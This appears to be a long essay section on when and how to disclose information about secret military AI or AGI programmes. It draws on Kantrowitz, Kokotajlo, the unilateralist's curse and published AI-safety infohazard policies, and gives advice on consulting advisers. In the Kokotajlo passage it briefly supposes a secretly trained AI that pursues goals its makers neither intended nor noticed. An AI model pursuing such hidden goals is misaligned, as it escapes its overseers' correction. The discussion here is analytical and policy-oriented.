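Oversight is about whether a programme should exist and who controls it, but outsiders can also notice that it doesn't work. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that this makes openness a military advantage. By openness he meant public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that adversaries would gain from it too, but claimed that a democracy gains more in a long peacetime rivalry.

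Kantrowitz's argument depends on the difference between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people have a reason to keep because their money or prestige depends on them. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the critic has to win a political fight against superiors, in technical language, with no outside experts to call on. Kantrowitz thought this mattered most when a project attempts a large advance, since a small one needs little new knowledge and will run into few serious errors.

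He also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually. People discover that they can use it to hide waste or outmanoeuvre a rival agency, others see that this is safe, and the practice spreads. A new organisation set up in an emergency may escape the problem for a while, because its staff arrive with the habits of open research. He explained the success of secret science in the Second World War this way.

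Gregory Lewis, the biosecurity researcher who favours differential disclosure, disagreed, arguing that reasons for and against secrecy in principle are little help in finding the right balance in practice. Most people value personal freedom and can imagine abuses of psychiatric detention, but they can't work out from that how much psychiatric detention a country should have. He also gave examples of secrecy working, such as differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking ciphers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) probably discovered years before academics published it. He thought that the habits of security services are closer to the right balance than those of universities, and that anyone who says secrecy does more damage every year should have to show it.

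Lewis is more convincing on steady decay, for which Kantrowitz gave no real evidence. The point about cherished errors holds even without steady decay, because a secret project can be bad at admitting mistakes from its first day. Neither man could measure the effect. Each also had a professional bias, and Kantrowitz admitted his. Scientists are rewarded for publishing, so they start out favouring openness, while insiders gain status from access to secrets.

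Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness" gives less support to leaking than its title suggests. He thought the positions of submarines should be kept secret. For President Reagan's planned missile shield, he wanted to protect the designs of decoys but have separate, unclassified research on whether decoys in general would defeat the shield. The same division works for a report on military AI. If an army says that its system can tell soldiers from farmers, outsiders need to know the claim and how the army tested it, but not which features the system looks for.

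### Kokotajlo on training AGI in secret

By Kantrowitz's reasoning, a secret AGI project might do rather well at first, because it would be new, urgent, and staffed by people trained in open research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", argues that those first months are the dangerous ones in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it, and predicted that they would keep AGI quiet for longer. During that time, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Both groups would be rushed, and the second would have reasons to believe that all was well. He thought the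 most likely result was an AI more capable than people, with goals its makers had neither intended nor noticed. If the project went well instead, the same few people would hold unprecedented power, and he expected even the well-meaning ones to be tempted by it.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and let whoever cut the most corners win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if Americans did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

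Under Kokotajlo's proposal, the public would know what the newest systems can do and could read the developer's safety case, its argument that the system is not dangerous. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have monitored access to models the company was using internally, and staff could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. The proposal would not make everything public, and terrorists still would not get the model's weights. Kokotajlo estimated that these changes would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems. He was not confident about the policies, but was somewhat more confident about his diagnosis.

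A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that disclosure would spread power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, so telling the president would merely transfer it from a company to the White House, and that no existing process could give humanity as a whole a real say. This is a serious objection to the essay's argument about power, but it doesn't affect the argument about safety, because ten thousand researchers could still find a fault that a few dozen had missed, whoever was in charge.

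The claim that rivals will know anyway is weaker than Kokotajlo's example suggests. Stalin did learn about the bomb from spies, but he ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. A government can know a fact for years and then act on it when it becomes public and embarrassing. The formal race models also don't show in general whether such news makes a race more dangerous.

Kokotajlo was arguing for orderly disclosure by companies, which is different from a stranger posting a fragment of inside information. His reasoning still helps someone with such a fragment judge whether it is worth publishing. News that a system has failed its safety tests, or that managers overruled the people running them, could bring in the outside scrutiny he wants, while an account of how the system was trained mostly would not.

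### Time to prepare and to negotiate

The value of early news depends on what people would do with the extra time. The American military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, but the public learned this from a book published in March 2026, according to Just Security. Congress's first serious attempt to regulate such systems came two months later. By then the Pentagon was processing targets about ten times as fast as it could before Maven. Rules are much easier to write for a system that an army is still testing than for one it already depends on.

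Publishing can also help people prepare their defences. Kantrowitz argued that open research on codes gives a country early warning of what an adversary might be able to break. A report that a foreign army has automated its hacking could likewise warn hospitals and power companies, but it would only alarm them if it came too late or they could do nothing about it.

Early disclosure might also help states reach an agreement, but the evidence for this benefit is the weakest. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, to try to prevent a nuclear arms race. They refused and agreed that Bohr should be watched in case he leaked. Stalin already knew from his spies, so telling him would have given away little and might have built some trust, though nobody can know whether he would have responded. Bohr was also proposing that one government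 approach another privately. A blogger's public accusation puts the accused government on the defensive, which is a poor way to start negotiations, but it may be the only way if every government involved prefers to say nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a writer has good evidence that the army of the writer's own country is secretly training a very large AI model. Four groups might learn of it: a rival state, civilian officials who could supervise the programme, AI safety researchers, and developers competing to build similar systems. For each group the writer estimates three numbers:

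- *r* is the chance that the group reads the report.
- *k* is the chance that it already knew.
- *v* is the net value, good or bad, of its learning the news.

Each group contributes *r* × (1 − *k*) × *v*, and the writer adds up the contributions. Every number below is invented, and the values are in arbitrary points. Saying nothing counts as zero.

| Group | *k* | *v* | *r* for a public post | Result of the post | *r* for a private briefing | Result of the briefing |
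|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.95 | −100 | 0.9 | −4.5 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Officials | 0.4 | +40 | 0.3 | +7.2 | 0.6 | +14.4 |
| Safety researchers | 0.2 | +10 | 0.8 | +6.4 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Competing developers | 0.5 | −20 | 0.8 | −8.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Sum | | | | **+1.1** | | **about +14** |

For the rival state and the public post, that is 0.9 × 0.05 × −100, or −4.5. The rival could do by far the most harm, but it adds less to the expected harm than the competing developers do, because it almost certainly has the information already.

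The post scores +1.1, slightly better than silence, but that result deserves little weight because it depends on how likely it is that the rival already knew. If that chance is 80 percent instead of 95, the rival's contribution grows to −18 and the sum falls to −12.4. The sum changes sign at about 94 percent, and nobody outside an intelligence service can tell a 95 percent chance from a 93 percent one. Briefing officials privately scores higher than the post under both estimates, at about +14 with 95 percent and about +13 with 80 percent. A calculation like this is therefore more useful for ranking options than for deciding whether a post is good or bad in itself.

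It can also show what to edit. If the harm from competing developers comes entirely from one paragraph about a training technique, cutting that paragraph removes the −8 and raises the post's total from +1.1 to +9.1.

Now suppose the writer discovers that the officials run the programme. Telling them is worth nothing, so the briefing falls to about −0.5, slightly worse than silence. The public post loses the same +7.2 and would stand at −6.1, but it can also reach voters, who may be the only people left with any power over the programme. If voters have a 0.2 chance of reading the news and a 0.05 chance of having known it, and their learning it is worth +50, they add 9.5 and bring the post to +3.4. (Counting voters in the first case too would raise the post to +10.6, still below the briefing.)

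The programme and its dangers are the same, but learning who is responsible for it has changed the writer's best choice from a briefing to a post. This is the strongest argument for going public about a secret that officials are keeping from the people meant to supervise them. It holds only if the rival is very likely to know the secret. If that chance is only 80 percent, even this post scores about −10.

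### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives no weight to readers who already knew the news, but an attention hazard works on exactly those readers. Suppose the rival already has the news in its files, and seeing it discussed in public gives a 10 percent chance of the same harmful reaction that fresh news would cause. That adds 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 × −100, or about −8.6, which lowers the first sum from +1.1 to about −7.5. The formula also treats reading and already knowing as independent. Officials who read posts about military AI tend to be the ones who follow the subject, so the benefit of reaching them is probably smaller than 7.2.

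The example also leaves out irreversibility: a writer who waits can still publish later, but publishing can't be undone. Its numbers can be used to estimate roughly what waiting could be worth. The post scores +5.6 if the rival already knows and −84.4 if it doesn't, so with a 95 percent chance that the rival knows, the average is +1.1. If the writer could find out for certain and then publish only if the rival knew, the average would be 0.95 × 5.6, or about +5.3. Finding out is therefore worth up to 4.2 points, nearly four times the value of posting immediately. Real inquiries never give certainty, and delay does its own harm if the army is about to use the system.

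A single value such as −100 can also leave out a small chance of something far worse. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the rival's reaction ends in a catastrophe worth −100,000, *v* for the rival doubles to −200 and the sum becomes −3.4. But anyone who adds a catastrophe to one side should also look for one on the other. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that officials who learn of the programme prevent an equally large disaster, *v* for officials rises from 40 to 140 and the sum rises to +14.6. Advocates of secrecy tend to think of the first kind of catastrophe, while Kokotajlo's essay is largely about the second. With stakes this high, the result depends almost entirely on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

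The guesses are also likely to be biased. Someone who has spent two months on a story will want to believe that the rival already knew, and an official whose project it concerns will want to believe the opposite. Anyone can get the answer they want by slightly changing one number. It helps to write down the estimates, with a reason for each, before multiplying them, and not to change them afterwards. Past cases can help check one of these estimates, the harm that officials predict.

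### How past predictions of harm turned out

The best-known recent test of this balance began in 2010, when Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. After WikiLeaks published the Afghanistan reports, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, said that it might already have on its hands "the blood of some young soldier" or of an Afghan family. The Pentagon set up a task force to assess the damage.

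Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leaks, testified for the prosecution at Manning's sentencing in 2013. He said he had no specific example of anyone who had died in reprisals because of the publication. He mentioned an Afghan whom the Taliban said they had killed over the leaks, but acknowledged under questioning that the man's name was not in the documents, and the judge disregarded that part of his evidence. Carr's statement that he had no specific example is fairly strong testimony, since the prosecution wanted to show harm and he had ample means to look for it.

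The leaks still did some harm. A senior State Department official told the same court that foreigners had become less willing to speak frankly to American diplomats. In 2011 an Ethiopian journalist, Argaw Ashine, fled his country after the authorities questioned him about a cable that named him. These harms were much less dramatic than the deaths Mullen had raised, and they came largely from names that readers did not need.

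Other predictions have failed in other ways. Erwin Griswold withdrew his warnings about the Pentagon Papers, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse some months after it first held back its GPT-2 language model. The NSA's objections to public research on codes were partly right. According to Kantrowitz, the agency's former director Bobby Inman feared that a few mathematicians publishing openly would alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes, and might lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Strong encryption did spread, and police and intelligence agencies still complain about it, but it also protects almost everyone's bank account. Inman foresaw the effect on his agency, but he was in a poor position to value the benefits to everyone else.

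Claims that a disclosure did terrible damage can be as hard to confirm as claims that it did none. In 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that American submarines were surviving because Japanese depth charges exploded at too shallow a depth. Charles Lockwood, the admiral in charge of submarines in the Pacific, later estimated that the disclosure led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. His concern was reasonable, because May had revealed exactly what the enemy needed to change. But it is difficult to separate the effect of May's remark from the effect of everything else the Japanese navy was learning about submarines by then.

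Officials do seem to exaggerate the dangers of publication, but the lack of visible harm after the WikiLeaks releases and the Pentagon Papers is weak evidence that their warnings are always false. An adversary who benefits from a leak has good reason to hide it. People named in a leak may escape harm because someone warned them in time. Publishers also often withhold the worst details, so the record mainly covers material that somebody had already judged safe enough to print. WikiLeaks itself initially held back about 15,000 of the Afghan reports.

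A short record also can't rule out rare disasters. If ten publications on a similar subject have caused no catastrophe, the risk per publication could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 harmless publications, and there aren't 300 comparable reports on secret AGI programmes.

The Senate's bills on military AI show that the benefits of publishing are just as hard to trace as the harms, so the absence of proof should not count against only one side. The record does support giving more weight to specific warnings than to general ones. An official who can point to a person the report would identify, or to a setting an enemy would change, gives the writer something to check and probably something to cut, unlike one who says only that lives are at risk.

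## Consulting others and the rules the AI safety community has tried

Someone weighing the benefits of publishing against the harms relies on their own estimates, and may have misjudged the most important ones. The obvious remedy is to ask someone else. This is especially worthwhile when several people hold the same information, because it will be released if even one of them wrongly decides to publish.

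### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each act alone, whoever judges the action most optimistically decides for everyone, so the action happens too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Plenty of people could have released them in the middle of the nineteenth century, and almost nobody did. But in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they became the country's most hated pest.

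Suppose *N* people hold a piece of information that would do more harm than good if it got out. Each estimates the value of publishing it, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly reaching a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent for five people and 88 percent for twenty.

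Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and each person judges correctly nine times out of ten. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high even when the average is about right. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

If the five people vote instead and accept the result, they publish a harmful item only if at least three of them are wrong about it, which has a 0.9 percent chance.

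The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic judge then decides for everyone, as when a single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. If the information is useful, and each of five people has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, a rule that lets any of them veto publication will suppress it 41 percent of the time. The table gives the chances for every possible voting rule.

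| Votes needed to publish, out of five | Chance that a harmful item gets out | Chance that a useful item stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can publish) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.001% | 41% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first extra vote. Requiring one other person to agree cuts the chance of a harmful release from 41 to 8 percent and hardly ever suppresses anything useful. A group that considers a harmful release far worse than a lost benefit can require four votes.

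These numbers assume that people make mistakes independently. Five friends who read the same blogs and trust the same expert may all make the same mistake, and a vote then leaves the risk close to the 10 percent that one person would have alone. A vote also works only if everyone follows it. If one of the five ignores the result, the chance that a harmful item gets out is at least 10 percent, whatever the other four decide. Szilard's 1939 proposal that physicists not publish on fission failed in much this way, because Joliot-Curie's team in Paris disagreed with it.

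Scientists have sometimes acted as a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines the next year. But the microbiologists knew who else was in their field, whereas people who have each noticed the same building in a satellite photograph usually don't know about one another and so can't vote on whether to publish.

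Bostrom and colleagues offer two substitutes that need no communication. One is to imagine a vote and publish only if most people in the same position would probably agree. The other is to require a higher estimated value as the number of people who could act grows. In their example, the true values of possible actions vary about as much as people's errors in judging them. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people the threshold is 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it is 1. So a writer who suspects that three others have the same document should publish if the benefit looks clearly larger than the harm, but not if it looks only slightly larger.

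A writer who is the only person with an item can still make ordinary errors but is not subject to the curse. It is therefore worth estimating early how many other people have the item. There may be two or three for a leaked memo, and thousands for a pattern in public procurement notices.

### Ellsberg and the case against conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical support for their advice is doubtful, because a good deal of progress has come from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among those people would have kept the papers secret.

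They reply that people may remember the times acting alone worked out well and forget the more numerous times it did not. They add that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the papers. They also say that pressure to conform was so strong in the past that the curse may have pushed behaviour closer to the right level. They suspect that this pressure has weakened in science, which would make the curse more dangerous now.

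*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that dissenters are still under pressure to conform because they face prison, lawsuits and lost promotions, and because people like to agree with their friends. The essay lists people who did good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It argues that people who favour inaction should point to specific harms. But it makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where it says everyone already understands the need for care.

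The examples of Tubman and Austin's rabbits can't show how often acting alone turns out well, because people chose both for their results. A reply to the essay makes the more useful point that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good, whereas many of Ellsberg's colleagues had helped to run the war that the papers discredited. People working on a secret AI programme are likely to have personal stakes too. An engineer who says nothing may think that publication would be dangerous, or may just want to keep a job and stay out of prison. A writer who counts that silence as a vote against publishing may be mistaking fear for a judgement about the common good.

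### Silence as the default

The AI safety community's own rules grew out of a narrower worry that research on making AI safe can also help make it more powerful. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI was doing theoretical work on how an advanced AI might reason, and it could not predict whether its ideas would turn out like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, the two examples it gave. Interval arithmetic, a method for keeping track of rounding errors, makes computers' answers more trustworthy without making computers any faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory looked just as abstract but ended up underlying modern machine learning.

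The other main reason was psychological. Researchers reported avoiding lines of thought because they did not yet know whether the results would be safe to share. They thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them develop ideas before deciding whether to publish them.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to judge recruits, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that the work was worth funding. Two years later its leaders said that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since MIRI thought the whole field had made too little progress, but it left few outsiders able to notice what was going wrong. Bourgon adds that MIRI made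 policy and public communication its priorities in 2023, and that it considers candour a good default. By then it was mostly telling people about a danger, which is closer to reporting on a secret programme than its research had been.

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, asked people on LessWrong to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. Leake's test was whether an idea would help people make AI safe more than it would help people make it powerful. Leake thought almost no ideas would pass, because the people making AI powerful are more numerous and have more money. Leake also argued that labelling an idea as dangerous would only advertise it. Leake admitted that researchers had no good place to share ideas privately, and suggested that they keep their ideas to themselves.

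Other researchers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test and don't know which ones work. He also thought that people who are afraid to say things become afraid to think them. Another asked whether the plea covered research on music generators, or on how monkeys see. These are good answers when the idea is an untested hunch, but weaker when a post includes experimental results, because a company can learn from those which idea to try.

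### Who decides

Even if researchers withhold their work by default, someone must decide on the exceptions. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, called for a shared policy to help researchers like her decide what to publish, which she wanted alignment researchers to debate among themselves. A critic replied that if a group draws up rules for withholding information from a whole field without consulting it, people will become defensive. Kosoy answered that the wider AI field was exactly the audience she wanted to withhold information from.

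Both had a point. A group can set rules for its own work without asking anyone, and outsiders can't expect a vote on what she tells them. But outsiders have no reason to trust the result of a rule they haven't seen. Someone else in the discussion suggested a more modest step, a public list of people who had agreed to give advice in confidence.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed set of rules that an AI safety organisation has published. Conjecture, a company in London, labels each project secret, private or public:

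- **Secret** information may go only to named individuals, and a written document lists them.
- **Private** information may go to a group, such as the staff of another organisation.
- **Public** information may go to anyone, and counts as permanently released.

A coordinator from the senior leadership knows about every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. Staff can ask for any new project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Private information can be made public only if every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agree. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a leader, loses their job.

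Conjecture justified the short lists by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21 percent. Any project member can veto going public, so a project with five members will often suppress harmless work, as the last row of the table shows. Conjecture accepted this because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. One reader complained that the policy mostly covered whom to ask and gave little guidance on how to recognise a hazardous idea. It does include five examples, one of which is letting outsiders learn that the company is interested in a technique that is already public.

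Large AI companies have revealed less. Anthropic has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release case by case, and has a formal review for difficult ones. Nothing obliges a company to do even this much. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, two of the main standards for managing AI risk, from the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO, did not require a committee to rule on withheld research in July 2026.

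Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, has described how an internal review can go wrong. If it is slow, researchers will find ways around it. Reviewers may refuse permission because refusing is safer for them personally. A company may also describe a trade secret as a danger to the public, and outsiders who can't see the research can't check whether that is true. The coalition suggests, among other things, a pool of outside experts, including social scientists and representatives of affected groups, who would advise on hard cases under non-disclosure agreements.

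None of these rules covers a researcher who hears a secret from someone at another organisation and thinks it is harmless. Thane Ruthenis (2023) proposed in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* that the researcher should keep quiet anyway. Researchers disagree about how AI could go wrong, and the correct view may look silly to most of them. If everyone repeated whatever seemed harmless to them, the few people with the correct view would have their worries ignored, or would stop confiding in anyone.

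Without an exception, the rule would let anyone silence others on a topic by declaring it secret. Ruthenis gave the example of a stranger in the street who announces that nobody must ever mention birds. The rule therefore exempts anything people already knew or later find out for themselves, so telling someone a secret never makes that person more likely to spread it. Ideally, Ruthenis added, a person who would have made the discovery alone a week later should have to keep quiet only for that week.

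People can struggle to be honest with themselves about whether they discovered something independently, because a hint can steer them to a discovery that then feels like their own. One reader also asked why someone who heard about a colleague's research directly from that colleague should have to keep quiet because a third researcher was worried. The rule is another veto if it lets any worried person silence everyone else.

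### What secrecy cost the people who tried it

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, wrote that he had accepted the case for secrecy when he joined the alignment community. After seeing the secrecy norms in practice, he thought people should use them only in exceptional circumstances. He attributed most of the damage to ordinary social dynamics and very little to bad intentions.

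His main argument is that most fields advance through large numbers of people building on one another's work, while secrecy norms suit a picture in which a few geniuses solve the problem. He imagined that in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, a rule had restricted every later advance to the experts of that year. Almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his early papers, and he could not have written them if current physics had circulated only among professors at a few universities. A small trusted group would also be too busy reviewing requests to do much research.

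Defenders of secrecy replied that some fields depend on a few large ideas, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information. This is a fair exception, but it does little to show who should be in the trusted group, because hardly anyone expected the theory before Shannon published it. Steven Byrnes criticised his colleague Millidge's test for information hazards because it ignored who was speaking and to whom, but the two men disagree less about the drawbacks of secrecy. Byrnes acknowledges in his comments that people can be bad at spotting hazards for years without finding out, since nobody tells them that an idea they kept back was harmless.

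People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have had strict norms about what to discuss for longer, and some of them have described the effect on newcomers. Senior specialists disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't fully explain their reasons without discussing it. Newcomers therefore learn by copying others. They keep to a short list of projects that everyone regards as safe to mention, such as protective equipment and disinfecting ultraviolet light, and they defer to senior people whose reasoning they have never heard. In the effective altruism movement, one funder's busy staff had come to act as gatekeepers.

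The norms also reduced trust in the field somewhat. Advanced protective masks for 1 percent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion and last about five years. A government considering that expense will want to know exactly which threat justifies it, and the advocates felt unable to say. One adviser reported that officials had become suspicious and that a backlash had started. A sympathetic university professor could not see how anyone expected to solve a problem whose nature they would not discuss.

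These are personal accounts, and nobody has measured how common the problem is. A grantmaker in the field agreed with much of the description but blamed secrecy for only part of the problem, because organisations also stay quiet to save time or avoid upsetting donors.

### A committee that has to give reasons

Under most of these rules, a person who withholds something never has to explain the decision to anyone outside the group. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed instead that researchers publish unless a committee approves a restriction. At a minimum, the committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. For claims that would help decide whether to release an AI system, a standing body would keep minutes.

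The committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is this, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could editing or limited sharing reduce the danger?
4. How much will the researchers disclose?
5. On what date, or after what event, will someone look at the decision again?

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. For each approved restriction, a public log would record what type of material the researchers had withheld, when the decision would be reviewed, and who had signed it. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was too close to the researchers, or that the delay had continued past its review date. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge.

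The proposal deals well with the complaint that secrecy is unaccountable, because a company hiding a trade secret would have to invent a threat and get named people to sign it. But it is untested, and the lead researcher, who sits on the committee, may want either the fame of publishing or the advantage of keeping quiet. Small groups may have trouble finding outside experts. Readers can also learn something from the log itself, as Flyorov did from the absence of fission papers, and an entry for an unusual type of material could attract the people it is meant to keep away.

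### From research ideas to somebody else's programme

Almost all of these rules concern ideas that the researchers came up with themselves, which makes withholding easier to justify. A theorist who withholds an unfinished theory can publish it later, and in the meantime deprives nobody of anything they had a right to. But citizens may have a right to know that an army is secretly training a large AI model, and the people hiding it may be doing wrong. Such news can also lose its use once the programme is finished, and it seldom contains anything that an AI developer could copy.

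| Rule | Default | What carries over to news of a programme |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Keep results inside | Working through the whole story in private before deciding what to release |
| Conjecture | Start risky projects as secret | A short list of who knows, and one person to ask in doubtful cases |
| Ruthenis | Respect another person's worry | Keeping a confidence unless the fact turns up independently |
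| Leake | Publish no ideas about AI | Caution about any passage that describes a new training technique |
| *Epistemic Norms* | Publish unless a committee objects | The five-part form and the review date |

MIRI's default is poorly suited to reports on secret programmes. If everyone who learned of such a programme stayed silent unless they could see a specific benefit to safety, the people running it would rarely be held accountable. Leake's argument depends on readers being able to build something with what they learn, so it hardly applies outside technical passages.

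Ruthenis's rule of respecting everybody's worries needs an exception for officials, who will always say that news of their programme is hazardous. Without one, they would control what the public hears. The rule makes sense for sources and advisers who share something in confidence, and its escape clause resembles a reporter's habit of looking for another source for a fact. If a former engineer mentions a site in confidence, and the site later appears in a public planning document that the writer would have read anyway, the writer can discuss what the document shows. Even then, the timing of the post may suggest that the engineer was a source.

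Conjecture's access list is useful to a team working on leaked documents, but Conjecture called such lists a minor security risk. Investigators who seized one would have the names of everyone involved, so it is safer to leave the source's name off the list. The five-part form suits a newsroom as well as a laboratory. The public log doesn't suit a single story, because announcing that someone is withholding news about a military site would start people looking for it. A writer can instead keep a dated private note of the decision and publish the note once the story is out.

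### Whom to ask

Conjecture's arithmetic about leaks applies to advisers too. Suppose only the writer has a harmful item, and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing it. If the writer asks two equally good judges and follows the majority of the three, that chance falls to 2.8 percent. But if each adviser has a 5 percent chance of leaking the item, the total chance of release is about 12 percent, which is worse than asking nobody. If each adviser's chance of leaking it is 1 percent, the total is about 5 percent, and asking four people is no better than asking two.

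The figures are invented, but they suggest showing the full story to only two or three discreet people. These people should also be likely to make different mistakes. For a report on a military AI programme, a good pair might be an editor who has handled national security stories and a technical specialist who can tell whether a detail is new. It helps if one usually leans towards publishing and the other towards caution. A second adviser adds little if both belong to the same organisation or learned what they know from the same mentor.

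When a report involves a confidential source or a classified document, the first person to consult is a lawyer. Someone with a security clearance is often a poor choice despite knowing the subject, because seeing the material may oblige them to report it.

Computer security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Partnership on AI points out that this is hard to copy in AI, where it is often unclear who could fix the problem. For news of a hidden programme, the only people to notify are the officials running it. They can still be worth consulting, since they may know of a specific danger that nobody else can see, but they should not help decide whether the public learns about their work.

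### How to ask without spreading the item

Experts can answer many questions without learning what the story is, which leaves them with very little to leak. A writer who suspects that a bunker hides a data centre can ask an electrical engineer how much power a command centre of that size would normally use. A translator can check one disputed sentence without seeing the rest of the document.

When an adviser does need the story itself, it is fairer to describe the type of information first and ask whether they want to hear more. The writer could say, "I have an unpublished claim about where a foreign army trains its AI, based on public records." The adviser can then decline before learning anything that could cause them trouble, or mention that somebody else is already working on it. Some forum users have suggested posting a vague question in public to see whether anyone warns them off. That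 is riskier, because the writer can't choose who reads the question, and an expert's warning would reveal to every other reader that there was something to find.

Conjecture asks its staff to share secrets in speech where possible, which is sensible for a first conversation. The advisers' conclusions are better written down, without the sensitive details, so that nobody can misremember them later. The advisers should reach those conclusions separately, because if the editor hears the specialist's opinion first, the editor's judgement is no longer independent and most of the benefit of asking a second person is lost.

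### How to settle disagreement

An exchange on the EA Forum shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on a procedure. Someone posted an argument for treating a possible information hazard more casually. A reader replied that the author should have discussed it first with the people who were most worried, and suggested taking the post down until he had. The author answered that he had already spoken to several people privately and heard nothing that changed his mind. The reader also observed that a public debate like this favours the less cautious side, because the more cautious side can't give its best reasons without revealing what it wants to protect.

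The author had consulted people, but he alone judged whether their objections were good enough, and this produces the unilateralist's curse. It is better to agree, before anyone reads the story, on how many votes are needed to publish it. With two advisers and the writer, two votes out of three is a reasonable rule for most reports. The writer might require all three for a passage that describes a method or a weakness in a defence.

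Many disagreements are about a single sentence, so an adviser who objects should say which sentence would do the harm, who would act on it and how, as in the first part of Navaie's form. Cutting that sentence may end the disagreement. A vague objection deserves less weight, just as it does from an official. An adviser who cannot share a reason with the writer can explain it to a third person they both trust.

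Other disagreements are about a fact, such as whether a rival government already knows of the programme. In these cases, the advisers can say what evidence would change their minds and give the writer a fixed time to look for it. A decision to wait should always come with a date or an event that reopens it, such as another outlet publishing the story. Otherwise the delay becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

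A writer who loses the vote should normally accept the result, even while still disagreeing. Bostrom and colleagues put this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The difficult exception is the case Ellsberg faced, where everyone available to vote belongs to the institution that is hiding something. Their vote shouldn't settle the matter, however many of them there are. The writer should look for an adviser who has no stake in the secret and can speak for the people it affects, such as a former judge or a human rights lawyer, and hold a second vote that includes this adviser. If even the adviser thinks the story should stay private, the writer has probably misjudged it.

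## Choosing how much to publish, where and when

When the writer and the advisers agree that a story should come out, they still have to decide in what form. There are several options between silence and printing everything. The table lists the options from least public to most.

| Option | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | It reaches people who can act and leaves an adversary almost nothing to read | The officials do nothing, or they are the ones hiding the programme |
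| Existence without method | Citizens can debate a programme without learning how to copy it | Readers fill the gaps with guesses, and news that a thing is possible may itself be the hazard |
| Redacted report | Readers see most of the evidence and reasoning | The remaining text gives away the missing part, or readers can't check the main claim |
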